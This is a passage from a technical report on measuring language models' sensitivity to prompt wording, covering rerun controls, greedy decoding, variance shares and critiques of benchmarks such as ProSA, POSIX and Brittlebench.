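Either figure alone is misleading. The raw 34% exaggerates the effect of the rewording, since most of that disagreement would have occurred anyway. The corrected 4% makes the effect look negligible, even though the rewording cut the chance of a "yes" by 20 percentage points, because the calculation squares the change in probability. With two possible answers, the excess disagreement equals (p − q)², so its square root gives the size of the shift, here √0.04, or 20 points.

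Over a whole benchmark, the square root of the excess is the root-mean-square shift in the chance of being right, an average that gives extra weight to large shifts. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* found a 10.6-point excess for Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, which corresponds to a large shift of about 33 points.

An average excess doesn't show how the effect is distributed across questions. An excess of 4% could mean that the probability of a given answer shifts by 20 percentage points on every question, or that 4% of questions reverse completely and the rest don't change. Distinguishing these cases requires many runs per question.

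Estimating the average takes much less work. Two runs of each wording per question are enough, provided the analyst counts disagreements between pairs of runs. With 1,000 questions, a rerun flip rate of 15% has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points.

Estimating the answer frequencies under each wording and comparing those instead brings the noise back. Suppose a model answers "yes" half the time under both wordings, and the analyst runs each one twice. The observed frequency of "yes" will be 0%, 50% or 100% for each wording, and the squared difference between the two frequencies will average 0.25. This looks like a typical shift of 50 points (the square root of 0.25), even though the true frequencies are the same.

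Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, demonstrated this bias by treating byte-identical prompts as though they were different wordings. Their subject was LLM judges, which are language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. With two calls per prompt, the frequency method gave Qwen a wording effect of 0.041, on roughly the same scale as the excess above, where 0.04 means 4 points. Counting pairs of calls gave −0.005. The true value was zero. (Estimates near zero will sometimes be negative by chance, and an analyst who discards those will overestimate the average.)

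Correcting for sampling noise can change which of two models looks more sensitive. Feng and colleagues estimated wording effects of 0.025 for Qwen3.6 and 0.019 for Gemma 3 before the correction, and 0.005 and 0.018 after it. Qwen's verdicts varied more across runs of the same prompt, so noise had inflated its estimate more. The reversal is well supported for the 50 items in that comparison, but the interval for the difference between the models just includes zero once it allows for a different choice of items.

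### Why greedy decoding is not a substitute

Many researchers decode greedily and skip the reruns. Flouro and Chadwick (2026) give the reasoning in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, where they write that greedy decoding "removes sampling noise entirely" and that any remaining variance is "structural", meaning that it comes from the model's internal pathways and not from the random seed. They greedily decode a response to each of ten paraphrases of a question and measure the share of responses that match the most common one. This share averaged 23.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, so typically only two or three of the ten responses matched.

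The argument is partly right. If a model always returns the same answer to the same prompt, a different answer to a new wording must be due to the wording. The flip is also a problem for someone who uses the model with greedy decoding. But the flip doesn't show how far the underlying probabilities moved. The table compares the near-tie from earlier in the report with the shift from 90% to 70%.

| Chance of "yes" under A and B | Sampled answers: disagreement between wordings | Sampled answers: disagreement between reruns | Excess | Greedy flips |
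|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 50% | 50% | 0.04% | 100% |
| 90% and 70% | 34% | 30% | 4% | 0% |

Under greedy decoding, a trivial change in answer probabilities can flip the answer every time, while a substantial change can leave the answer the same. A greedy flip rate depends heavily on how many questions the model is nearly undecided about, so two models with equally large shifts in probability can have very different flip rates.

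Flips are also harder to interpret when answers are long, because a changed word early in the prompt can tip a close choice between two tokens, and everything the model writes afterwards may then differ. The final answer is then much like a new random sample from the answers the model could have reached. Suppose 80% of the solution paths a model might plausibly follow on a mathematics problem lead to the correct answer. Two wordings that send it down unrelated paths would produce one correct and one incorrect answer about 32% of the time, even if neither wording made the problem harder. These flips would be repeatable under greedy decoding, but calling them structural would suggest a more systematic effect, since an extra space in the prompt might cause just as many.

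Feng and colleagues tested the effect of temperature directly by having Qwen3.6-27B judge 40 pairs of answers, using 48 wordings of the instructions and both orders of the answers, with four calls for each combination. Identical calls disagreed 35% of the time at temperature one and 0.6% of the time at temperature zero. The corrected wording effect rose from 0.011 at temperature one to 0.054 at temperature zero. If every verdict had been for one answer or the other, this would correspond to the typical shift between two wordings growing from about 11 points to 23.

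Lowering the temperature can make a model's answers to each wording more consistent across runs while widening the gap between wordings. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering "yes" to one wording and a 40% chance with another at temperature one. At temperature 0.2, the chances become about 88% and 12%, and at zero they become 100% and 0%.

The usual measures did not show the increase in the corrected effect. On the same calls, agreement across prompts rose from 0.57 to 0.71, and the average difference in correctness between two wordings fell from 0.32 to 0.10. A researcher who looked only at these figures would conclude that a lower temperature had made the judge less sensitive to wording. The corrected effect also increased for Gemma 4, though by less. It increased for both models in follow-up tests on 320 new items and 24 new wordings.

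### Variation that remains at temperature zero

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives two reasons why hosted models show variation like the 0.6% disagreement between identical calls. Other users' requests in the same batch affect the calculation, as in the Feynman experiment described earlier, and successive requests often go to different chips. In the paper's example, GPT-4.1's reported token probabilities for the one-letter prompt "x" fluctuated over two weeks.

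*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across several chips, batch sizes and models, and found these fluctuations negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. So a rerun is most likely to flip a greedy answer on the same questions where a slight change of wording can flip it.

Most of this variation doesn't show up in aggregate scores. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a test of models that interpret images and video, ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times at temperature zero and found standard deviations below 0.5 points on all five tasks it checked. Such stable scores don't rule out a somewhat larger number of flips on individual items, since flips in opposite directions can cancel. *Projected Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models to solve hard problems, describes greedy decoding as deterministic but also reports that a repeated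 greedy evaluation didn't reproduce its scores exactly.

The temperature stated in a paper may not have been applied. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a study of models taking a graduate economics exam, notes that OpenAI's API returns an error when a user sets the temperature of a reasoning model. According to DeepSeek's documentation, its reasoning model accepts the setting but ignores it. In the study, DeepSeek R1 answered the same problem correctly twice at "temperature zero", but its workings differed.

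Researchers who run open models themselves can force a fixed order of arithmetic, though according to *GYROval* this reduces throughput by about a third. Users of hosted models aren't guaranteed a fixed order, so they need to measure the variation by resending identical prompts.

### Decoding seeds and training seeds

In papers, "seed variance" can refer to variation across decoding seeds or across training seeds. A decoding seed controls the random choice of tokens when a fixed model writes an answer, and a rerun control measures only this kind of variation. A training seed controls random choices made while building the model, such as the order of the training data, so changing it produces a different model.

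The best-known measurements of decoding variation come from *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), which ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics benchmarks. It reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points between runs. Two of the benchmarks are so small that one question is worth 2.5 to 3.3 points, which implies tests of 40 and 30 questions.

The upper end of that range, 15 points, is suspiciously high. Even if a model had a 50% chance of answering each of 30 questions correctly, independent answers would give a standard deviation of only 9.1 points. The 15 may be the gap between the best and worst runs, or something other than token sampling may have varied. Either way, when each wording is run only once on one of these tests, a difference of several points between two wordings is very weak evidence of prompt sensitivity.

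Training seeds can affect scores far more than decoding seeds. In *Projected Distillation*, three models that differed only in training seed scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The paper puts the variation between training seeds at about 50 times the variation between decoding seeds. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found a smaller but still important effect when it repeated one training recipe with different seeds. With greedy decoding on a fixed benchmark of 1,000 items, training variation was roughly twice the sampling error of ±3.4 points. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) had earlier trained 7-billion-parameter models that differed only in seed, to learn how large an improvement must be before a developer can credit it to better data or settings.

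This variation cannot explain why one finished model answers two wordings differently, but it matters for claims that a type of model or training method reduces prompt sensitivity. Flouro and Chadwick, for instance, report that removing 32% of Qwen3-0.6B's parameters raised its agreement across paraphrases from 23.8% to 55.9%. To attribute this gain to compression in general, they would need to repeat the compression with several seeds. Their other results already give reason for caution. On 50 arithmetic questions, agreement rose only from 29.6% to 31.6%, and on 50 factual questions it fell from 44.0% to 23.2%.

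### Three published measures that lack a rerun control

*ProSA*, *POSIX* and *Same Question, Different Answers* all measure changes on individual questions, but none reports reruns of identical prompts. Their results are therefore vulnerable to sampling noise, though to different degrees.

In *ProSA*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote 12 prompt templates for each of four benchmarks and tested eight open models with greedy decoding. For each question, their PromptSensiScore is the average difference in correctness over all 66 pairs of templates. If a model is right with 11 templates and wrong with one, 11 of the 66 pairs disagree and the score is 0.17. The benchmark score is the average over questions, so it equals the flip rate between two randomly chosen templates.

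Zhuo and colleagues generally regard a score below 0.1 as showing high robustness. Even if wording had no effect, a model that samples its answers and has the same chance of success on every question would need to be right at least 94.7% of the time to meet that standard. Greedy decoding avoids sampling noise but makes the score depend on near-ties. Zhuo and colleagues' data fit that explanation, since the three models they examined were less confident on questions with higher sensitivity scores.

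On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the hosted models GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had surprisingly high sensitivity scores of 0.15 and 0.14, compared with 0.07 for the less accurate Llama-3-70B. Zhuo and colleagues found that Llama tended to fail hard problems with every template, while GPT-4o often solved them with some templates and not others. GPT-4o may have been sensitive to the wording, or it may have had an intermediate chance of solving those problems however they were worded. Running the same template several times would help distinguish these explanations.

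The missing control matters even more in their tests of open-ended answers. GPT-4 graded responses to three versions of each request in Arena Hard Auto, a set of 500 difficult user queries, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average difference in score between two versions ranged from 0.249 to 0.266 across the five models tested. The average difference between Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B was only slightly larger, at 0.275. A large part of both figures probably comes from variation in the responses and the grading, since a careful rewording is unlikely to affect quality almost as much as switching to a model nearly nine times the size. Without reruns, there is no way to tell how large that part is.

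*POSIX* uses probabilities instead of answer flips. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024) have a model write one response to each wording, then calculate how probable that response would be under every other wording. The index is the average absolute log ratio of the response's probabilities under the original and the other wording, divided by the number of tokens in the response. Apart from rounding, identical prompts always give an index of zero, so sampling noise can't create sensitivity where there is none.

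The index also correctly ranks the two cases that greedy decoding gets wrong. For one-token answers, it is 0.04 when an answer's probability changes from 51% to 49%, which flips the greedy answer, and 0.25 when the probability changes from 90% to 70%, which doesn't.

The index still depends on which response the model happened to write, and Chatterjee and colleagues use only one per wording. The index is also hard to relate to mistakes. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, Llama-2-7B scored 0.16 for paraphrases and 1.12 for changes of template, which correspond to typical changes in probability by factors of about 1.2 and 3.1 per token. But the models generated five tokens, and the choice may need only one letter, so a template that changes what the model writes after the letter could raise the index without affecting the choice.

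In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih and colleagues say they used deterministic decoding to attribute any variation to the model rather than to sampling. The near-tie problem therefore applies to all 13 of their models. The four GPT models also ran through an API, where identical prompts may not return identical answers.

Their headline figures also come from measures that can give different rates for the same model and benchmark. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4.1's result for the original wording differed from the majority result in 3.1% of cases, but at least one wording disagreed with the others in 15.1%. The paper's highest rate on the second measure was 47.6%, for Qwen-3 0.6B on the same benchmark. Questions had more than eight paraphrases on average, so occasional inconsistent answers are enough to produce a high rate on this measure.

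The appendix includes the probability that two randomly chosen paraphrases get different labels, calculated with the formula 1 − Σpₐ² from the start of this section. Calculating the same probability from repeated, sampled runs of each wording would have given the control directly. The group did compare wordings with reruns in its later paper.

### Studies that reran the prompt

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, tested models that use footage of a robot to score its progress on a task from 1 to 5. Other systems can use these scores to train robots, so it is a practical problem if the score depends on how the task is phrased. A "score crossing" occurs when the same footage gets a failing score of 1 or 2 under one paraphrase and a passing score of 4 or 5 under another. In the main results, which use one call per paraphrase, this happened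 for 48% to 61% of recordings with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 5% to 16% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the type of paraphrase.

Most of the models ran at temperatures well above zero, so some crossings could have been noise. As a control, Jeung and colleagues sent each of 300 combinations of footage and instruction to the same model ten times. Averaged over seven models, the standard deviation was 0.09 between reruns and 0.52 between paraphrases. Subtracting the rerun variance from the paraphrase variance leaves a standard deviation of √(0.52² − 0.09²), or 0.51, so noise accounts for almost none of the variation between paraphrases. The gap was wide for every model. Llama 4 Scout had the noisiest reruns, with a standard deviation of 0.16, but its standard deviation between paraphrases was 0.79.

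This is good evidence that the scores depend on the wording, but it doesn't show how often identical prompts would produce a crossing. Ten scores that include a crossing must have a standard deviation of at least 0.45. Flash-Lite's standard deviation between reruns averaged 0.14, so at most 31% of its combinations could have crossed in ten identical calls, and probably far fewer did. Even that limit is well below the 48% to 61% that crossed over about nine paraphrases. For GPT-5.1, the limit is 20%, which is higher than its 15% crossing rate when the paraphrases only swapped synonyms. Jeung and colleagues could have settled this by reporting the crossing rate across their ten reruns.

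*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026) uses a control that matches its main measure. Each puzzle lists statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob" and asks whether one person is in front of another. An equivalent version turns some statements around ("Bob is behind Amy") and shuffles the list. The answer is always yes or no, so the square root of the excess gives the typical shift in probability.

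| Model | Disagreement between versions | Disagreement between reruns | Excess | Typical shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 3.6% | 8.5 points | 29 points |
| GPT-5 | 14.3% | 6.3% | 8.0 points | 28 points |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 27.9% | 22.0% | 5.9 points | 24 points |

Qwen is the least reliable of the three models on these puzzles, mainly because its answers vary so much from run to run. Almost four fifths of its disagreement also appears when the prompt doesn't change. Qwen looks about twice as sensitive as the GPT models on the raw figures, but its typical shift is slightly smaller than theirs.

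Subtracting the flips between reruns from the flips between versions is exact only if the reruns cover both versions of each puzzle. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 94.1% on the original version to 87.1% on the equivalent one, so its answers to the equivalent version probably vary more between runs. Rerunning only the original would therefore make the excess look too large.

Jiang and Zhai also report a "chance-corrected" agreement, but it does not account for how often reruns of the same prompt disagree. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two independent answers, given how often the model says "yes" overall. For a model that says "yes" half the time, the expected disagreement is 50%. GPT-4.1's reruns disagreed only 3.6% of the time, because it answers most puzzles the same way on every run.

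The GPT-5 results used minimal reasoning, and more reasoning removes most of the disagreement between versions. With high effort, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer to both versions in 99.4% of pairs for lists of up to 1,024 people, so there was almost no disagreement for noise or wording to explain. But on a separate set with 2,048 people, its accuracy was 94% for the original version and 65% for the equivalent one. Something about the equivalent version made those puzzles harder, because random variation between runs flips answers in both directions and can't plausibly cause a 29-point drop across 200 pairs.

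*FormInv* (2026) took eight samples per item and attributed only about 2 points of its flips to chance. *Compared to What?* (2026) tested changes to a prompt against both ten samples of the original prompt and a set of paraphrases.

Rerunning a prompt many times doesn't help if the comparison is unfair. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) collected 30 responses to each of five prompt variants for questions about H5N1 bird flu. It converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then measured how similar the lists were. For repeatability, it compared the lists for individual responses to the same prompt, but for reproducibility, it averaged the 30 lists for each variant and compared the five averages.

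Averaging removes most of the run-to-run noise from the comparison between variants but leaves it in the comparison between reruns. Suppose individual responses to one prompt have an average similarity of 0.80. Two averages of 30 responses each to that prompt would then have a similarity of about 0.99. A model could therefore wrongly appear more consistent across wordings than across reruns. The paper warns that its reproducibility scores are less precise because they use only 10 comparisons per prompt instead of 435, but more comparisons wouldn't remove this bias. A fair control would compare the original average with the average of 30 new responses to the same prompt.

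## Dividing the variation among question, wording and run

Comparing flips between wordings with flips between reruns shows whether wording matters. Several recent papers also divide the total variation in a model's results among its sources, and report that prompts account for a third of it, or half. The fraction assigned to one source is its *variance share*. Estimating separate shares for the question, the wording and the run requires several wordings of each question and several runs of each wording, but many studies run each wording only once.

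### The three parts

Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let p be the model's chance of answering one question correctly under one wording. The variance of the scores has three parts:

- The question part is the variance, from question to question, of the average p over all wordings. It is large when some questions are easy for the model and others hard.
- The wording part is the variance of p among the wordings of a single question, averaged over the questions.
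- The run part is p(1 − p), averaged over all questions and wordings.

Together they equal μ(1 − μ), where μ is the overall accuracy.

Suppose a model has a 95% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of a test and a 55% chance in the other half, whatever the wording. Its accuracy is 75%, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25, or 0.1875. Each question's chance lies 0.2 from the average, so the question part is 0.2², or 0.04. The wording part is zero, and the run part is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.1475.

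If a researcher tests many wordings but runs each only once, answers to the same question will still change from one wording to the next. Without repeat runs, the researcher can't separate sampling noise from the effect of wording, and so attributes 79% of the variance (0.1475/0.1875) to "prompt", although wording has no effect in this example.

No statistical method can separate the effect of wording from run-to-run variation in the single-run data, because a very different model would produce the same data. That model never varies between runs, but answers half the questions correctly under 95% of wordings and the other half under 55%.

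| | Question | Wording | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares if answers vary only by chance | 21% | 0% | 79% |
| True shares if answers depend only on wording | 21% | 79% | 0% |
| Single-run analysis of either model | 21% | 79% | not measured |

Running each wording a second time distinguishes the two models, because the first model's reruns disagree 29.5% of the time and the second model's never do. In general, the run part of the variation is half the flip rate between reruns, and the wording part is half the amount by which the flip rate between wordings exceeds the rate between reruns. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the flip rate is 17.2% between wordings and 6.6% between reruns, so the wording part is 0.053 and the run part is 0.033. A single-run study would have reported their sum, 0.086, as the effect of prompts, which is 62% more than the wording part.

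No standard correction for sampling noise applies to single-run results. In Jiang and Zhai's logic puzzles, reruns accounted for about 30% of the disagreement between versions for GPT-4.1 and 79% for Qwen3.5-27B.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) makes the same point about benchmarks that use a language model as the judge: "a single-run design cannot compute its own noise floor". Anand audited 628 papers and found that only 17% to 20% stated whether the researchers had run their evaluation more than once. Repeated runs also help only if the model generates a new response each time. In Anand's experiment, the service that passed requests to the models had stored earlier responses, and at first it returned byte-identical copies for 99.8% of the repeated calls. An analyst who missed this would have concluded that the judges were perfectly consistent.

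### Half the variance in Brittlebench

The best-known variance shares come from Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues released in March 2026 and revised that October. They altered the prompts of six multiple-choice benchmarks in 15 ways and ran eight models once on each version. Six were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and the other two were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They attribute about half the variance to prompts in most of the open models and over 25% in the two commercial ones.

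Romanou and colleagues derive the three-part formula in an appendix, then assume that the run part is negligible because decoding was "approximately deterministic". They acknowledge that they can't check this with one run, and call the prompt component an upper bound. The bound is probably looser for some models than for others. They ran Claude at temperature zero, but GPT-5, which they used with minimal reasoning, doesn't accept that setting, so its prompt component contains an unknown amount of sampling noise. The instructions also allowed the models to reason before answering, which makes their answers more likely to change by chance between runs, even under greedy decoding.

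If a model is right 70% of the time, the total variance is 0.21, and a prompt share of one half is 0.105. That corresponds to a flip rate of 21% between two randomly chosen versions of the prompt. Most of those flips could cancel out in the average, so the prompt can account for half the variance without changing the score by half.

The published accuracies suggest that most of the variation attributed to prompts cancels out across questions. Averaged over the six benchmarks, Qwen3-32B scored between 74.0% and 81.5% on the original prompts and the 15 altered versions, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. These shifts in accuracy make up about 0.3% of the variance in its individual answers. For Llama 3.1 8B, the most fragile model, they make up about 2%. Shifts on single benchmarks can be larger, but Qwen3-32B's accuracy would need a standard deviation of around 28 points to account for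 half the variance. So nearly all of the "prompt" half consists of questions that go from right to wrong under one version and from wrong to right under another. Both a real wording effect and a rerun of the same prompt can produce these changes.

The share also depends on which alterations the researchers chose. Romanou and colleagues note that a more aggressive set would mechanically increase it. Their set already includes some severe alterations, such as typos, which by default have a 50% chance of changing each word. The analysis pools all 15 alterations, so it doesn't show how much of the variance comes from paraphrases.

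### What the average drops show

The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret than the shares. Romanou and colleagues sort the alterations into four groups. Word-level changes include typos, missing function words and stray spaces. Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt. Additions include a persona and an emotional appeal. Paraphrases are GPT-4o's rewordings of the question. The table shows the average drop across the six benchmarks, in points, for the most harmful alteration in each group.

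| Model | Word-level changes | Padding | Additions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

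The headline figure of "up to about 21%" comes from the padding test on Llama 3.1 8B, where putting quotation marks around the prompt cut accuracy from 43.5% to 21.9%. Guessing among four options would give about 25%, so some of the drop may come from answers that were missing or in the wrong form.

For seven of the eight models, the worst of three paraphrases lowered accuracy by at most about one point, and both Llama 3.1 models did slightly better with every paraphrase than with the original. Romanou and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by standardising the language. These results give little support to the idea that rewording a question lowers a model's accuracy, though some individual answers may still have changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right.

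GPT-5 appears to be an exception, with a drop of 5.7 points, but its other scores make this doubtful. Ten of the 15 alterations, including all three paraphrases, gave GPT-5 an accuracy between 68.3% and 70.4%, against a baseline of 74.0%. Putting spaces around punctuation lowered its accuracy by 3.7 points, but lowered no other model's accuracy by more than 1.1 points. So many unrelated alterations are unlikely to have such similar effects. Some unreported difference between batches of runs, such as a setting, could have lowered all ten scores by about four points. If so, the paraphrases themselves lowered GPT-5's accuracy by between 0.5 and 1.6 points. Rerunning the original prompts alongside the paraphrases would test this explanation.

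The appendix gives 95% intervals for these drops, calculated by redrawing the six benchmarks at random. They show how much the result depends on which benchmarks were included, but they don't account for run-to-run noise or the choice of questions within a benchmark. The interval for GPT-5's paraphrase drop runs from 0.7 to 12.4 points, so the drop varied greatly between benchmarks. A shared offset would not show up in the interval, because every redraw would use the same baseline run. Several of the other paraphrase intervals start at or just above zero, apparently because of a floor in the calculation, so they can't provide evidence that a small drop is real. For example, Llama 3.1 70B's estimated drop is −0.01, just outside its own interval of 0.00 to 0.98.

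The word-level drops are better supported. They are at least 7 points in seven models and 6.5 in the other, and every interval stays above 3 points. Romanou and colleagues found the largest effects when they tested two open models on programming. Word-level changes cut Llama 3.3 70B's score on HumanEval from 47.6% to 1.8%, because the models copied the broken words into their code, writing "numbe r" for "number". A rerun could not cause a drop nearly that large, though the drop reflects a failure to clean up the input more than a failure to program.

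### Rankings that a rerun could also change

Romanou and colleagues report that a single alteration changes the ranking of the six open models in 63% of cases. A case counts if any two models change places, so the figure depends heavily on how close the models' scores are.

A rerun alone can change how models rank. Suppose each model is tested on 500 questions and 10% of its answers change in correctness between reruns. The run part is then 0.05, and a score has a run-to-run standard deviation of √(0.05/500), or 1 point. Two models whose true accuracies are 1 point apart will change order between one run and the next about 36% of the time, compared with about 15% if they are 2 points apart and 3% if they are 3 points apart. With six models spaced 2 points apart, at least one pair will change order in roughly half of all reruns.

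The gaps between models in Brittlebench vary. On average over the benchmarks, the two 70-billion-parameter Llama models are 1.7 points apart and neighbouring Qwen models about 3, while Llama 3.1 8B trails by 21. Less noisy reruns would also reverse the order of fewer pairs of models. So chance could explain anything from a small part of the 63% to most of it.

The mildest alterations can roughly substitute for the missing reruns. Putting spaces around punctuation changed no open model's average accuracy by more than 1.1 points, but the rank correlation with the original order was only 0.91, where 1 means an identical order. Swapping two adjacent models in a ranking of six lowers the correlation to 0.94, so adding the spaces had about the same effect as one or two swaps per benchmark. When the prompts included worked examples, even the least disruptive alterations changed the ranking in about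 half the tasks. Much of the 63% may therefore reflect models that were too close to rank reliably on one run.

Some of the reversals are clearly real. Qwen3-8B led Qwen3-4B by 2.8 points on average with the original prompts but trailed by 6.5 with quotation marks around the prompt. Padding with quotation marks also lowered the average rank correlation to 0.67, well below the level for mild changes.

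### Prompts that ask for something different

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) includes the repeated runs that Brittlebench lacks. The researchers gave 12 models ten prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle, and ran each prompt 100 times per model. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas from 1 to 5, and the researchers also counted the ideas. Because there was only one task, the study divides the variation among model, prompt and run, with no share for the question.

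| Share of variance | Model | Prompt | Model and prompt combined | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originality, all ten prompts | 40.9% | 36.4% | 12.1% | 10.6% |
| Originality, four minor variations | 63% | 11% | 7% | 19% |
| Number of ideas, all ten prompts | 51.3% | 4.2% | 10.8% | 33.7% |
| Number of ideas, four minor variations | 61% | 0.3% | 6% | 33% |

The third column of figures covers cases where a prompt affects some models differently from others. The rows for all ten prompts follow the published shares. The rows for the minor variations are estimates from the means and standard deviations that Haase and colleagues published for each model and prompt.

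The 36.4% figure is a fair measure of how much prompts can steer a model, but not of prompt sensitivity, because some of the prompts ask for originality, and a model that gives more original answers to them is following instructions. One prompt tells the model it is "the most creative person on the planet", another says "be bold, be weird", and a third warns against generic ideas.

Four of the prompts were meant as minor variations: a rephrasing, a formatting rule, a change in the order of information, and a version full of typos. Among these, the prompt's share of the variance in originality falls to about 11%, below the run's share of about 19%.

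Even 11% is too high for wording alone, because two of the variants also change the request. The rephrased prompt adds a request for "inventive, unusual, or imaginative ideas", and the reordered one adds an instruction to focus on "inventive, surprising, or resourceful purposes". They scored 3.63 and 3.59 on average, compared with 3.49 for the original. The formatting and typo versions, which add no such request, scored 3.51 and 3.48. These two scores differ from the original by at most about a fifth of the typical run-to-run standard deviation of 0.09.

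The averages hide real effects on some models. The formatting rule, which banned titles and colons, lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 4.03 to 3.82 and raised GPT-5.2's from 3.50 to 3.65. With 100 runs per prompt, the standard errors are below 0.02, so neither change is noise. Haase and colleagues can establish this only because they repeated every prompt. Differences this small would often be hard to distinguish from chance with a single run.

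The 33.7% run share is also an average across models, and a few very erratic models account for most of it. With the original prompt, the number of ideas had a standard deviation of 1.4 between runs of Llama 3.3 70B and 132 between runs of GPT-5.1. A single run is therefore a much better guide to some models than to others.

### Cultural values measured at two temperatures

Variance shares matter for claims about what models believe as well as for test scores. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) gave 12 models ten questions from international values surveys, on subjects such as religion, abortion and national pride. Other researchers had used the same questions to place models on a map of the world's cultures. Nguyen and Ahmad measured how much each model's answers varied over ten random seeds with one prompt, and over 30 versions of the instructions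 before the question. They added the two standard deviations and divided the sum by the spread between models. This "noise-to-signal ratio" was above 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that they could assess.

The comparison between seeds and prompts isn't fair because, for the nine open models, the researchers sampled the ten seeds at temperature one but ran the 30 prompts at temperature zero. The seed figure measures sampling noise that is absent from the prompt figure, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless. In 14 cases, an open model's answers varied between seeds but were the same for every prompt version that produced a usable answer. The prompt runs used greedy decoding, so wording may still have changed the model's answer probabilities without changing its answer.

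For GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both sets of answers were sampled at the default temperature, so the two spreads can be compared. But the variation between prompts already includes run-to-run noise, and adding the seed figure counts that noise twice. On the abortion question, GPT-4o's answers on a ten-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.03 across runs of one prompt and 0.98 across the 30 prompts, which shows no sign that wording added anything. The published ratio is 1.38, but counting the noise once gives 0.67. Wording does seem to matter on a question about national priorities, where GPT-4o's standard deviation was 0.42 across runs and 1.14 across prompts.

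Nguyen and Ahmad report a seed spread of zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on every question. They explain that Anthropic's API has no seed setting, and they treat the figure as a lower bound. They could have measured sampling noise without a seed by sending the same prompt ten times at the default temperature.

In their most striking result, a change in tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, comparable to the distance between some countries. Since Mistral ran at temperature zero, sampling can't explain the move, though near-ties could have exaggerated it. On two of the questions, Mistral gave usable answers to only 18 of the 30 prompts. The tones also may not be equivalent, since one set of prompts asked for a "direct" or "frank" answer and another for "honest thoughts". The study gives good reason to distrust precise positions on the map, but it doesn't show how much of the uncertainty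 comes from wording. The researchers would need to run all 30 prompts several times at one temperature to find out.

### Treating wordings as a sample

Educational researchers faced a similar problem with essay marks, which depend on the student, the topic and the examiner. *Generalizability theory*, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, provides a way to estimate how much each source contributes to the variation in marks and how far a result would hold with other topics and examiners. Researchers who apply it to language models treat wordings, runs and sometimes models as the conditions of measurement.

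The method first estimates the variance from each source (a *G-study*), then uses those estimates to predict the precision of other designs (a *D-study*). Between the two stages, the researcher has to decide which wordings count as acceptable alternatives. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, stresses that a paraphrase that adds a marking criterion is a different instrument rather than another wording of the same one.

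Kishore's tutorial uses simulated marks for 120 pieces of writing, with four wordings of the marking instructions, three models and five runs. Reruns of the same wording and model agreed closely, with reliability between 0.91 and 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The reliability of a single mark was lower, at 0.74, for generalizing to other wordings and models. Running the same wording and model five times raised it to 0.78, while running four wordings once each raised it to 0.84. Kishore set the variances that produced these figures, so they illustrate the method and are not evidence about real models.

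The reason for the difference is that repeating one wording averages out only the run part. For one model and one question, the error variance of an average over V wordings with R runs each is

(wording part)/V + (run part)/(V × R).

For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the variance is 0.053 for wording and 0.033 for runs. With 12 calls per question, twelve runs of one wording give an error variance of 0.056, four wordings with three runs each give 0.016, and twelve wordings with one run each give 0.007. The last design gives the best estimate of the model's average chance of success across wordings, but it can't separate the effect of wording from noise. Measuring prompt sensitivity within the same 12 calls requires repeated runs of each wording, which leaves fewer wordings and a less precise average.

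A small set of wordings gives a poor estimate of the wording variance. In a simulation with four wordings, Kishore estimated the variance in overall severity at 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten checked paraphrases. Haase and colleagues report much narrower intervals for the share of variance due to prompts, such as 35.8% to 37.1% for originality. But they resampled runs of the same ten prompts, so the intervals don't show how much the share might change with ten other prompts.

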